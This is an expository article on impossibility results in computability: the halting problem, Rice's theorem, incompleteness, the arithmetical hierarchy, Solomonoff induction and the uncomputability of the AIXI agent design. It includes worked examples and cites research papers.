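# Impossibility results in computability and idealised agent designs

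## Programs, undecidability and degrees of uncomputability

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems a mechanical procedure can solve with unlimited time and memory. Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others founded it in the 1930s. Its best-known results show that for some precisely stated questions, many of them about computer programs, no program gives the right answer in every case. These results matter to research in decision theory and artificial intelligence that describes agents in the abstract, because many of those agents have to reason about programs.

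An idealised agent design specifies what an agent should do as a mathematical function of what it has observed, ignoring how long a computer would need to work that out. For example, a perfect chess player examines every possible continuation to the end of the game, then picks a move that guarantees the best result. Chess has finitely many continuations once the rules force a draw in endless games, so a program for this design exists, although no computer could finish running it. Other designs may require an agent to predict surroundings that could be any program at all, or to work out what another agent will do from its source code. Such a specification contains a question about what an arbitrary program does, and theorems about programs determine whether any machine could carry it out, even with unlimited time.

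### Turing machines and the halting problem

To prove that no procedure exists for some task, one first needs a definition of "procedure". Turing gave one in 1936, in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has an endless tape of squares, each blank or holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head reads and writes one square at a time, and the machine is always in one of finitely many internal states. A finite table of rules determines each step. For example, if the machine is in state 3 and the head is over a 1, a rule might make it write a 0, move one square to the left and go to state 7. The machine halts when the table has no rule for its current state and symbol. Its input is what is on the tape at the start, and its output is what is on the tape when it halts.

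Nobody has found a mechanical procedure that this simple device cannot carry out, and the usual programming languages compute exactly the same functions if they have unlimited memory. The Church–Turing thesis is the belief that the device can carry out every mechanical procedure. It lets us discuss programs in general without mentioning tapes. The arguments below rely mainly on two facts about programs. A program is a finite text, so it can serve as the input to another program, or to itself. And there is a universal program, an interpreter, which takes the text of any program p and an input x and runs p on x step by step.

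A function is *computable* if some program always stops with the right answer. A yes-or-no question about infinitely many cases is *decidable* if a single program stops with the right answer in every case. The halting problem is such a yes-or-no question: does a given program p eventually halt on a given input x, or does it run for ever? Turing's own version concerned whether a machine that prints the digits of an infinite decimal ever stops printing new ones. The halting version became standard in the 1950s.

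Suppose that a program H decides the halting problem. From H one can build a program D, which takes the text of a program p as its input and does this:

1. Run H to find out whether p halts when its input is its own text.
2. If H answers "halts", go into an endless loop.
3. If H answers "runs for ever", halt.

D is a valid program, since H always stops with an answer. When D runs on its own text, it either halts or runs for ever. If it halts, then H, which is always right, returned "halts" in step 1, and step 2 sent D into an endless loop, so D does not halt. If it runs for ever, then H returned "runs for ever", and step 3 made D halt. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

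Logicians call this a diagonal argument. In a table with a row for every program and a column for every program text used as input, D differs from each row p at column p, on the diagonal. D therefore matches none of the rows, and since every program has a row, D cannot be a program.

The proof also applies to real, imperfect software. Let H be a program that never gives a wrong answer about halting but sometimes gives none, and build D from it in the same way. H cannot answer whether D halts on its own text, because either answer would be wrong. So H runs for ever on that question, and D, which runs H in step 1, runs for ever too. Anyone who accepts that H is never wrong can follow this reasoning and conclude that D never halts on its own text, even though H cannot give that answer. A programmer can patch H with a special rule for D, but the same construction then produces a different D that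 the patched H cannot answer for.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice showed in a 1951 doctoral dissertation, published in 1953, that undecidability extends beyond halting to almost every question about what programs do. Rice's theorem is that no property of programs that is both *semantic* and *non-trivial* is decidable. A property is semantic if any two programs that halt on the same inputs, with the same outputs, either both have it or both lack it. It is non-trivial if at least one program has it and at least one does not.

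For the proof, suppose that a program R decides such a property. Take a program that never halts on any input, and call it null. Assume that null lacks the property. (If null has it, use the opposite property instead, which R decides equally well with its answers swapped.) Since the property is non-trivial, some program g has it. Now take any program M and input w for which one would like to know whether M halts on w, and write a new program T that treats its input x as follows:

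1. Run M on w and discard the result.
2. Run g on x and return the result.

If M halts on w, then T always gets past step 1 and behaves like g, so T has the property. If M runs for ever on w, then T never reaches step 2, whatever x is, so it behaves like null and lacks the property. R's answer about T is therefore also the answer to whether M halts on w. We can write down the text of T by simple copying, without running it, so R would give a method for the halting problem that always stops. No such method exists, so R cannot exist either.

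The theorem applies to the property "returns the square of its input". With any squaring program as g, the construction turns a detector of squaring programs into a detector of halting ones. The theorem does not apply to "contains an if-then-else statement", which depends on how the program is written and can be checked by reading its text. "Halts on input 0 within 1,000 steps" is a less obvious exception because it sounds like a description of behaviour. Two programs that compute the same function can differ in speed, so the property is not semantic in Rice's sense, and it can be checked by running the program for 1,000 steps.

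Some questions about programs remain undecidable even when every program considered is known to halt on every input. For example, no method can decide which of these programs return only even numbers. Given any program M, we can write a program that takes a number n, runs M on a blank input for n steps, and returns 1 if M has halted by then and 0 if it has not. This program halts on every n, and it returns only even numbers exactly when M never halts. A method that could decide whether it returns only even numbers could therefore decide whether M halts, which is impossible in general. The theorem still allows a method that answers correctly about many programs and gives no answer for the rest, so in AI safety it rules out a perfect checker but permits useful partial ones.

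### Programs that use their own code

In the halting proof, somebody has to hand D its own text. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 removes that need. In its general form, it concerns any computable way f of turning program texts into program texts: for every such f there is a program e that computes the same function as its own transform f(e). In practice this means that a programmer may always include the instruction "let *me* be the text of this very program" and go on to use *me* in any computation. Here is an example in the language Python:

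```
s = 's = %r\nme = s %% s\nprint(len(me))'
me = s % s
print(len(me))
```

The first line stores a template with a gap marked %r. The second line fills the gap with the template itself, which reproduces the full text of all three lines. The third line counts the characters in that text and prints 67. Changing the last line, both in the program and inside the template, would make the program do something else with its own code, such as run it or pass it to a checker.

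The general proof also feeds a text to itself. For any program u, let d(u) be the text of a program that, on input x, runs u on the text of u, treats the output as a program, and runs that program on x. Constructing d(u) from u only requires rearranging text. Let v be a program that turns u into f(d(u)), and let e be d(v). On input x, e runs v on the text of v, obtains f(d(v)), which is f(e), and runs f(e) on x, so e and f(e) behave alike.

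This tool gives a second, short proof of Rice's theorem. Suppose that R decides a semantic property that g has and h lacks. Let E be a program that obtains its own text and runs R on it. If R outputs that E has the property, E then behaves like h. Otherwise, E behaves like g. R is wrong about E in both cases. The same construction defeats any general method, including methods of prediction and verification, whose output a program can compute and then contradict.

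### From halting to incompleteness

Although no general method decides whether a program halts, mathematicians can often prove that a particular loop never ends, without having to run it forever. Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem of 1931 limits what such proofs can establish, and it has a short derivation from the undecidability of the halting problem.

A formal theory, such as Peano arithmetic or the standard set theory ZFC, consists of axioms and rules of inference. A theory is *listable* if a program can print all its theorems one after another. The usual theories are listable, because a program can generate every text in order of length and print the conclusion of each valid proof. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves is true. Numbers can encode the steps of a computation, so the usual theories can express "program p never halts on input x" as a statement of arithmetic.

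Suppose a sound and listable theory proved every true statement of the form "p never halts on x". Then one could decide the halting problem by alternately running p on x for one more step and checking whether the next theorem listed is "p never halts on x". If p halts on x, the run will eventually show it. If p never halts on x, the theorem will eventually be listed. Because the theory is sound, that theorem is never listed when p does halt, so the procedure always stops with the right answer, which is impossible. Every sound, listable theory that can express such statements therefore fails to prove at least one true statement of the form "p never halts on x". It doesn't prove that p halts on x either, because that statement is false and the theory is sound.

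This argument shows that there is a gap without locating it. The recursion theorem produces an example. Let G be a program that obtains its own text, lists the theorems of the theory, and halts if it ever finds the theorem "G never halts". If the theory proved that statement, G would find it and halt, and the theory would have proved a falsehood. So there is no such proof, G searches for ever, and "G never halts" is a true statement that the theory cannot prove. Adding it as a new axiom yields another sound theory, for which one can write another program of the same kind. (Löb's theorem, from 1955, comes from similar self-reference and concerns what a theory can prove about its own proofs.)

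Half of the result requires only consistency, the absence of contradictions, which is a weaker assumption than soundness. Any theory that can follow a finite calculation can prove that a program halts if it does. If such a theory proved "G never halts", G would halt, and the theory would prove that too, contradicting itself. A consistent theory of this kind therefore cannot prove "G never halts". To show that the opposite statement has no proof either, Gödel's own proof needed a technical condition stronger than consistency but weaker than soundness. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a cleverer sentence for which consistency is enough to show that neither the sentence nor its negation can be proved.

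### Semi-decidable, limit-computable and beyond

If p halts on x, one can confirm it by running p and waiting, but if p does not halt, the wait never ends. A question is *semi-decidable* when some program confirms every yes-case in finite time but may run forever on a no-case. Halting is semi-decidable, but non-halting is not. If it were, one could decide halting by running the two confirming programs in alternation until one of them stopped. In general, a question is decidable exactly when both it and its negation are semi-decidable.

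An extension of Rice's theorem due to Rice and Norman Shapiro describes which semantic properties are semi-decidable. If a program has a semi-decidable property, some finite set of its input-output pairs guarantees it, meaning that every program that produces those pairs also has the property. Intuitively, this is because the only general way to find out what a program does is to run it, and a finite run covers only finitely many inputs. The property "returns 0 on some input" meets this condition, but "halts on every input" does not, because no finite set of pairs guarantees it. Its negation, "fails to halt on some input", does not meet the condition either. The null program has that property but produces no input-output pairs, so every program would have to have it.

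A program can sometimes converge on the right answer to a question that it cannot decide. For example, a program can guess endlessly whether p halts on x, starting with "does not halt" and running p for one more step before each new guess. If p halts, the program changes its guess to "halts" and keeps it there. The guess changes at most once and is eventually right, but while it is "does not halt", the program gives no signal of whether it is final. A question is *limit-computable* if a program's successive guesses converge to the right answer in this way, without the program having to signal when its guess is final.

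Other limit-computable questions may need many revisions. One example is how many of 1,000 given programs halt on a blank input. The guess starts at 0 and goes up by one each time another program halts, so there can be up to 1,000 revisions. Someone who knew the final number could run all the programs side by side until that many had halted, and would then know that the others never will. A whole number from 0 to 1,000 fits into ten bits, so ten correct bits would settle 1,000 halting questions.

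The *arithmetical hierarchy* ranks questions like these by how many alternating "there exists" and "for all" quantifiers it takes to state them, starting from a condition that a program can check. A program can check whether "p halts on x within t steps", and putting "there exists a t" in front of this condition gives the halting question, which is in Σ₁. The negation of the halting question starts with "for all t" and is in Π₁. The second level adds one alternation.

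| Level | Form | Example | What a program can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | there exists | p halts on x | confirm every yes |
| Π₁ | for all | p never halts on x | confirm every no |
| Δ₂ | both Σ₂ and Π₂ | exactly one of p and q halts on x | make guesses that converge to the right answer |
| Σ₂ | there exists, for all | p halts on only finitely many inputs | keep a running guess that settles down if the answer is yes and changes for ever if it is no |
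| Π₂ | for all, there exists | p halts on every input | ring a bell for ever if the answer is yes and only finitely often if it is no |

For the Σ₂ example, the running guess is the largest input on which p has halted so far. For the Π₂ example, the program runs p on inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on in order, and rings the bell each time p halts. Neither procedure produces guesses that converge to the answer, and no procedure can do so for "p halts on every input". The proof repeats the diagonal argument one level up. Suppose a single program made guesses about every p, and the guesses always converged to the right answer. Let E be a program that obtains its own text and, on input x, searches the guesses about E from stage x onwards, halting if it finds a "no". If E halts on every input, the guesses about E settle on "yes" at some stage, so E runs for ever on any input beyond that stage, which is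 a contradiction. If E fails to halt on some input, the guesses settle on "no", so E finds a "no" and halts on every input, which is again a contradiction.

*Oracles* offer another way to describe the levels. An oracle is an imagined device that answers in one step questions that an ordinary program may be unable to answer. Joseph Shoenfield proved in 1959 that programs with an oracle for the halting problem can decide exactly the limit-computable questions. But these programs have a halting problem of their own, and the original proof, almost word for word, shows that none of them can decide it. A stronger oracle decides that problem but leaves another undecided, and so on without end. If an idealised agent's specification is at Δ₂, an ordinary computer can at least produce a series of guesses that converges to what the agent would do. No ordinary computer can do this for a specification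 above Δ₂.

### One program and all programs

*Undecidable* applies only to infinite families of cases. Nothing so far shows that the behaviour of any particular program is impossible to find out. For one program p on one input x, there is a program that always halts and gives the right answer to the halting question. It is either the program that prints "halts" or the one that prints "runs for ever". People may not know which of the two is right, but not knowing the answer doesn't make the question undecidable. The same goes for any finite collection of programs, since a program can contain a list of the right answers. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the halting question, starting from a blank tape, for every Turing machine with five states and two symbols. There are about 16.7 trillion such machines, and the slowest of those that halt takes 47,176,870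 steps.

The Riemann hypothesis supplies a striking example of a single program. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859 as a claim about where a certain function, the zeta function, takes the value zero, and it controls how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Jeffrey Lagarias showed in 2002 that it is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, and H(n) for 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n from 1 upwards,

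σ(n) ≤ H(n) + e^H(n) · ln H(n).

For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32, so the inequality holds by about 0.32. A program can work through every n, calculating the right-hand side to ever more decimal places, and halt if it finds an n that breaks the inequality. This program halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

While the hypothesis was open, nobody knew whether the program halts. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, found in collaboration with the AI model Claude. The program therefore never halts. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day, and several independent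 checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two more checkers also accepted it, and their developers have formally proved, assuming set theory, that these two never accept a false proof.

Alpöge's proof is consistent with the halting theorem, which rules out one program that is right about every p and x, because the proof concerns only one p. Checking the proof is also consistent with the theorem. A program can decide whether a given text is a valid proof of a given statement by going through it line by line, and it always stops. Finding a proof is harder, since a search through all possible proofs ends only if one exists. A correct proof settles what the program does even before anyone understands the result. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) describes the journey from the announcement to "rigorous human understanding"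 as one that "will undoubtedly be arduous".

A proof checker can confirm that a formal statement has been proved, but people still have to make sure that the statement expresses the claim they care about. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, showed this with a deliberately misleading Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Instead of an exact equation, it used a form of subtraction that returns 0 whenever the true result would be negative. The pair 3 and 3 therefore satisfied the formal statement for every even number from 6 upwards, although among the 999,998 even numbers tested, the pair adds up only to 6. All six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the formal statement was true. For the Riemann hypothesis, the communities around Lean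 and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, guarded against this kind of error by using two independent tools to compare what Alpöge had proved with Mathlib's definition, which experts had already examined.

The real Goldbach conjecture was still open in early December 2026, and it too corresponds to a program. The program goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, checks whether each is the sum of two primes, and halts at the first that is not. Computers have checked every case up to 4 × 10¹⁸ and found no exception, so the program runs for a very long time, but nobody knows whether it runs for ever. Mathematicians do know whether the earlier program halts, but this difference between the two programs lies only in the state of mathematics in 2026. Both belong to the same undecidable family, as they did when both questions were open.

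A particular theory, such as ZFC, might be unable to prove or refute Goldbach's conjecture. Logicians call such a statement *independent* of the theory. Many also call it "undecidable", which is confusing because the word then describes a single statement rather than a family of cases. Calling the conjecture independent is a much stronger claim than calling it unproved. A proof that ZFC cannot refute the conjecture would also prove that the conjecture is true, because if it were false, some even number would be a counterexample, and ZFC could confirm that by calculation.

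Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson gave explicit machines for all of these situations in 2016. They described a Turing machine with 4,888 states that halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false and one with 5,372 states that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. They also described a machine with 7,910 states that ZFC cannot prove to run for ever, if ZFC is consistent. This last result is relative to ZFC, because for any program that never halts, some sound theory proves that it never halts. One can simply add the fact to a sound theory as an axiom. Gödel's theorem rules out a single listable sound theory that does this for every such program. An agent that relies on proofs normally works within one fixed theory, so it faces this limit even where a person free to adopt new axioms would not.

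Many questions about programs are decidable but would take too long to answer in practice. For example, "Does p halt on x within t steps?" is decidable, since one can run p for t steps. No general method does much better than that. Suppose that a program always answered such questions in far fewer than t steps. One could then write a second program that obtains its own text and uses the first to find out whether it will itself halt within t steps. If the answer is yes, it loops forever, and if the answer is no, it halts at once, with fewer than t steps used. The answer is wrong in both cases, so the first program cannot exist. Even a question of a hundred characters can set t to 10⁸⁰, which is far too many steps to run.

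Real computers have finite memory. A computer with one megabyte of memory and no outside input can be in at most about 2^8,000,000 different states, a number with about 2.4 million digits. If it runs for more steps than that, it must have returned to an earlier state, and it will repeat the same loop for ever. The halting problem for this computer is therefore decidable by running it past that number of steps, although nobody could ever do so in practice.

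## A computable predictor for every computable sequence

The simplest idealised design only makes predictions. It reads a sequence of 0s and 1s and guesses each bit before seeing it, with unlimited time and memory. It *learns* a sequence if all its guesses are right from some point on. A sequence is computable if some program prints it bit by bit for ever. The ideal is a single program that learns every computable sequence.

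A predictor is not computable if it goes through all programs in order of length and copies the next bit from the first one whose output agrees with the data so far. Some programs print a few correct bits and then run forever without printing another. The predictor would have to solve the halting problem to decide whether to keep waiting or move on to the next program.

### Putnam's argument

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam proved that no computable method of prediction can eventually pick up every computable pattern. He was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to define how strongly any body of evidence supports any prediction. According to Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, Putnam held that such a definition should eventually pick up any computable pattern, since scientists would, and that a program should be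 able to calculate it, since otherwise it is not a method.

For any program P that reads a finite string of bits and always stops with a guess at the next bit, there is a computable sequence on which P is wrong about every bit. The first bit of the sequence is the opposite of P's guess on the empty string, the second is the opposite of its guess after the first bit, and so on. The sequence is computable because a program can print it by running P at each step and flipping the answer.

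For example, let P guess whichever bit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie:

| Step | Bits so far | P's guess | Actual next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 4 | 101 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1010 | 0 (tie) | 1 |
| 6 | 10101 | 1 | 0 |

The result, 101010…, is very simple, and a program that guesses the opposite of the last bit predicts every bit after the first. As with the halting problem, patching P only produces a new diagonal sequence, which the patched P fails to predict. Letting P output probabilities doesn't help either, because the next bit can always be one to which P gives a probability of at most 1/2, or barely more if its probabilities can only be computed to finite precision.

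Carnap replied that physicists would never consider some of the patterns Putnam wanted a method to detect, such as a law that the objects at prime-numbered positions are red. Carnap would consider only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. If such a law is deterministic, the sequence eventually repeats, and a simple program can learn all such sequences. Carnap's restriction therefore avoids the diagonal argument, but it excludes most computable patterns.

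Putnam thought that scientists avoid the problem in another way, by always using the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data. This method will eventually settle on the right computable hypothesis if somebody proposes it. But Sterkenburg, building on work by Kevin Kelly and colleagues, points out that if a program generates the hypotheses, the program and the method together form a computable predictor, which has a diagonal sequence like any other.

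### How complex a good predictor must be

Since no program learns every computable sequence, the next question is how many a program of a given size can learn. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a sequence is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The sequence 000… has a very low complexity, while 10,000 coin tosses followed by endless 0s almost certainly have a complexity of about 10,000 or more. The choice of programming language changes these values by at most a constant, because an interpreter of fixed length can run programs from one language in another. The complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that makes the same guesses.

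A simple predictor can learn some very complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn the coin-toss sequence, because every term after the tosses is 0. However, Legg (2006), in *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved that a predictor P that learns *every* sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. A short piece of code can print P's diagonal sequence by running P and flipping its guesses, so the sequence's complexity is at most that of P plus a constant c. P does not learn this sequence, so the sequence's complexity must be above n. P's own complexity is therefore more than n − c.

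A predictor only slightly longer than n bits can learn every infinite sequence printed by a program of at most n bits. Let h be the number of programs of at most n bits that print forever. The predictor has the value of h built in. After seeing k bits, it runs all programs of at most n bits side by side until h of them have printed k + 1 bits, which always happens because at least h programs get that far. It then copies the next bit from one of these that agrees with the data. Once k is large enough, none of the programs that stop printing reach k + 1 bits, and the data have ruled out every remaining program that prints a different sequence, so the predictor makes no more mistakes. Since h is less than 2^(n+1), it fits into n + 1 bits, and the rest of the predictor adds only a constant and a term that grows like log n.

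No program can calculate h for every n. If one could, it would need only n as input, which takes about log₂ n bits, and it would produce predictors far shorter than the minimum length Legg proved.

Legg showed that every formal theory has a threshold for n above which it cannot prove that any program learns every sequence of complexity up to n, although such programs exist. This limits how powerful a predictor people can find by writing candidates and proving that they work. The proof uses a program S that lists the theorems of the theory until it finds one of the form "P learns every sequence of complexity up to n", and then prints P. S consists of a fixed text and the number n, so any P that it prints has a complexity of at most a constant plus a few times log₂ n. But if the theorem is true, P has a complexity of at least about n, which is impossible for large n. Legg puts the threshold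 in the order of 1,000 for reasonable choices of theory and machine. The paper states the result for consistent theories, but the proof needs the stronger assumption that the theory proves no false statements of this form. A stronger sound theory may prove that more powerful predictors work, up to its own threshold.

The difficulty comes entirely from sequences that take extremely long to compute. Legg also describes a single short predictor that learns every sequence for which some program prints the first n bits in fewer than 2^n steps, for all large n. After seeing n bits, it runs every program of at most n bits for 2^(n+1) steps and predicts the next bit from the first one that matches the data. This adds a time limit to the obvious plan from the start of the section, so the predictor never waits for ever. It is impractically slow, needing up to about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ steps after 30 bits. It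 still fails on its diagonal sequence, but no program can print that sequence within the time limit. Any other computable time limit could replace 2^n.

### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff, one of the inventors of Kolmogorov complexity, proposed a different compromise, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous. The predictor must still learn every computable sequence, but it no longer has to be a program.

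Take a universal machine that reads its program from one tape, bit by bit, and writes its output on another without ever erasing anything. Toss a fair coin to choose each bit of the program. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with the string x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum runs over the programs p that make the machine's output begin with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. It leaves out any program that only adds bits to one already counted. The probability that the next bit is 1, given x, is M(x1)/M(x). Suppose, unrealistically, that only two programs print x, one of 10 bits that continues with 0 and one of 15 bits that continues with 1. The shorter program has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so the next bit is 0 with probability 32/33, or about 97%.

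If a program of 100 bits prints the sequence, then M gives every initial stretch of the sequence a probability of at least 2^(−100), however long it is. That probability is the product of the probabilities that M gave to the successive bits. Each time M gives the true next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the product at least halves, so this can happen at most 100 times. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) reports that if the data are instead drawn at random from a computable probability rule, and a predictor given the rule makes E errors on average, then M makes about E plus a term of order √E.

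Putnam's argument proves that M is uncomputable. If a program could calculate M's predictions, M's diagonal sequence would be computable, and M would give the true bit a probability of 1/2 or less at every step. But M can do so only finitely often on any computable sequence. The argument doesn't refute M, because it applies only to predictors that a program can calculate.

M is also a *semimeasure*, which is like a probability distribution except that the values for x0 and x1 can add up to less than the value for x. This happens with M because some programs print x and then run for ever without printing another bit, so they count towards M(x) but not towards M(x0) or M(x1). The shortfall is the probability that the output stops at x. To remove it, one can rescale the two predictions at each step so that they add up to 1, or leave out the programs that eventually stop printing.

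Leike and Hutter determined how far each version is from being computable. In the table, a value belongs to a level of the arithmetical hierarchy if the question "is the value greater than the fraction q?" belongs to that level.

| Version | Probability of a string | Prediction of what follows |
|---|---|---|
| M | Σ₁: a program can approach it from below | Δ₂: limit-computable |
| M, rescaled | Δ₂ | Δ₂ |
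| Infinite outputs only | Π₂, not limit-computable | Δ₃, not limit-computable |
| Infinite outputs only, rescaled | Δ₃, not limit-computable | Δ₃, not limit-computable |

We can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever another program p has printed x. The total never falls, so it is always a lower bound on M(x). A prediction is a ratio of two values of M, and its approximations can rise or fall as the two totals grow. They still converge, but none is guaranteed to be a lower bound.

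Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short proof that no method can approximate M's predictions from below. Suppose one could. We start a sequence with 1s and use the method to search for a number of 1s after which M gives another 1 a probability above 1/2. The search succeeds because this probability approaches 1 along the sequence 111…, and the method confirms in finite time that it exceeds 1/2. We write that many 1s, then a 0, and repeat the search from there. The resulting sequence is computable and contains infinitely many 0s, but just before each 0, M gives a 1 a probability above 1/2. This contradicts M's success on every computable sequence.

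The versions restricted to infinite outputs are harder to compute because they depend on which programs print for ever. Whether a program does so is as hard to decide as whether it halts on every input, which is not limit-computable. Leike and Hutter turned this into a proof by building a universal machine on which two values of the restricted prior encode the answer to such a question. The values are equal if the answer is no and differ by a known amount if it is yes, so converging approximations to the prior would give converging answers. The table's lower bounds for the infinite-output versions are therefore proved only for specially built universal machines.

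### Whether an uncomputable ideal can guide practice

Solomonoff called the prior a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data. Leike and Hutter think that an ideal is useful only if an ordinary machine can approximate it, so they require it to be at least limit-computable, as M's predictions are. The case for this particular ideal is that it follows from modest-looking requirements. Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, derive it from four. The predictor must express its guesses as programs, make consistent choices when the stakes change, initially treat programs of the same length alike, and keep to its choice when new data agree with it. (AIXI is an agent design that extends the prior from predicting to acting.)

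The choice of universal machine determines what it means to treat programs alike. Sunehag and Hutter give the example of a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. A code that first separates fruit from vegetables gives the carrot a probability of 1/2, while a code with one symbol for each object gives it 1/3. Similarly, a sequence with a 100-bit program on one universal machine may need a 10,000-bit program on another, and the guaranteed limit on mistakes rises with the program's length.

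Defenders of the prior reply that the choice of machine matters less as data accumulate, because all versions of M converge to the right predictions for any computable source. They answer the complaint that M is uncomputable by saying that programs can approximate it. Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that these two replies are in tension. The convergence result holds for the uncomputable M, but computable approximations to different versions of M need not converge to the same predictions. This may be because, by Putnam's argument, every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence, and different predictors may fail on different ones.

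Sterkenburg doubts that "approximate M" is useful advice. Anyone who uses M must at some point stop improving the approximation and make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which cannot learn every computable sequence. If no program can decide when to stop, nobody has a procedure to follow. Also, for any computable predictor one can design a universal machine on which that predictor counts as an approximation to M, so the advice doesn't rule out any computable predictor. Sterkenburg recommends that researchers ask which assumptions about the data their method makes and when those assumptions are reasonable.

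This disagreement affects how researchers explain modern machine learning. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) states the idea in its title. Sterkenburg discusses another 2025 paper, in which Mingard and colleagues chose a neural network's parameters at random and found that the network was much more likely to compute functions with short descriptions, as measured by a standard compression method. They saw a similarity to Solomonoff's prior. Sterkenburg considers the finding interesting but thinks the comparison adds little, because the finding concerns one computable measure of simplicity, which will suit some data and not others.

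Sterkenburg's objection is strong against any claim that a practical method inherits M's success on all computable sequences. Legg's time-limited predictor shows that a program can keep the same kind of guarantee for a smaller class of sequences. But its designer has to choose the time limit in advance, and that choice is the kind of assumption about the data that Sterkenburg wants researchers to examine.

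## AIXI, the agent that plans over all computable environments

Solomonoff's predictor does not influence the sequence it reads, but an agent's actions affect what it sees next, so an agent has to predict the results of many possible courses of action and then pick one. Hutter (2000), in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, described an agent called AIXI that does this for every computable environment at once. AIXI weighs environments much as Solomonoff's prior weighs sequences, and it plans by examining every possible future. Researchers still use AIXI as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, though it notes that a significant gap remains between the theory and current practice.

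### How AIXI chooses an action

At step t, the agent takes an action a_t from a finite set. The environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. An environment ν is a rule that gives the probability ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t) of receiving the percepts e₁ to e_t if the agent takes the actions a₁ to a_t. AIXI's hypotheses are all the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. These include every computable environment, and also some that may stop responding partway, like the programs in Solomonoff's prior that print a few bits and then no more. AIXI combines them into a mixture:

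ξ(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t) = Σ w_ν · ν(e₁…e_t ‖ a₁…a_t)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses. Each has a positive weight w_ν, which is larger for environments with shorter programs, and the weights add up to at most 1. If the agent will live for m steps, its action at step t is

a_t = argmax Σ max Σ … max Σ (r_t + … + r_m) · ξ(e₁…e_m ‖ a₁…a_m)

The "argmax" picks the action a_t that makes everything to its right as large as possible. The first Σ sums over all percepts e_t that might follow, the next "max" picks the best action a_{t+1} for each of those percepts, and so on up to the last action a_m and the last percept e_m. The actions and percepts before step t have already happened. Because each "max" comes after the sums over earlier percepts, each planned action can depend on what the agent will have seen by then.

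Suppose AIXI can press one of two buttons and has only two hypotheses about their rewards. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 under both. The right button always gives 0 under the first hypothesis, which has a weight of 3/4, and always gives 1 under the second, which has a weight of 1/4. With two steps left, pressing left twice yields 1. Trying the right button first yields 2 with probability 1/4 and 0.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.875, so AIXI presses left. With four steps left, pressing left throughout yields 2, while trying the right button first yields 4 with probability 1/4 and 1.5 otherwise, for an average of 2.125, so AIXI tries the right button. AIXI explores when it has enough steps left to benefit, without any special rule for exploration.

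For an agent that runs forever, the formula multiplies the reward at step k by a discount γ_k, and the discounts have a finite sum. Without discounting, there may be no best policy (a policy is a rule that gives an action for every history). *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of a button that gives a reward of 1 − 1/t if the agent first presses it at step t, and nothing afterwards. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that never presses the button gets nothing. The *value* of a policy is its expected discounted reward, scaled so that a reward of 1 at every future step has a value of 1.

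### Why no program can be AIXI

The mixture ξ is uncomputable, for the same reason as Solomonoff's prior. Leike and Hutter proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) that AIXI's actions are also uncomputable, whichever universal machine supplies the weights. This needed a separate proof because one can sometimes tell which of two numbers is larger without being able to calculate either.

Suppose that a program π computes an optimal policy for ξ. Let μ be the environment that pays 0 as long as the agent does what π would do, and pays 1 at every step from the agent's first deviation onwards. The contradiction arises as follows:

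1. Since π is computable, so is μ. It is therefore one of AIXI's hypotheses and has some weight w above 0.
2. Let π act in μ. Every reward is 0, and μ gave each of these percepts a probability of 1, so the probability that ξ gives to the whole history never falls below w. It can never rise either, so it levels off. Once it is almost level, ξ is almost certain that the rewards will stay at 0 for as long as the agent follows π. The value of continuing with π therefore approaches 0.
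3. The data never count against μ, so its weight after any amount of data is still at least w. In μ, deviating now would earn 1 at every future step. The value of deviating is therefore at least w.
4. At some step, the value of continuing with π falls below w. Deviating is then better, so π is not optimal.

For any fixed, finite lifetime, the optimal policy is a finite table, so a program can store it. The theorem for finite lifetimes is therefore that no single program takes the lifetime as input and produces the optimal policy for every lifetime.

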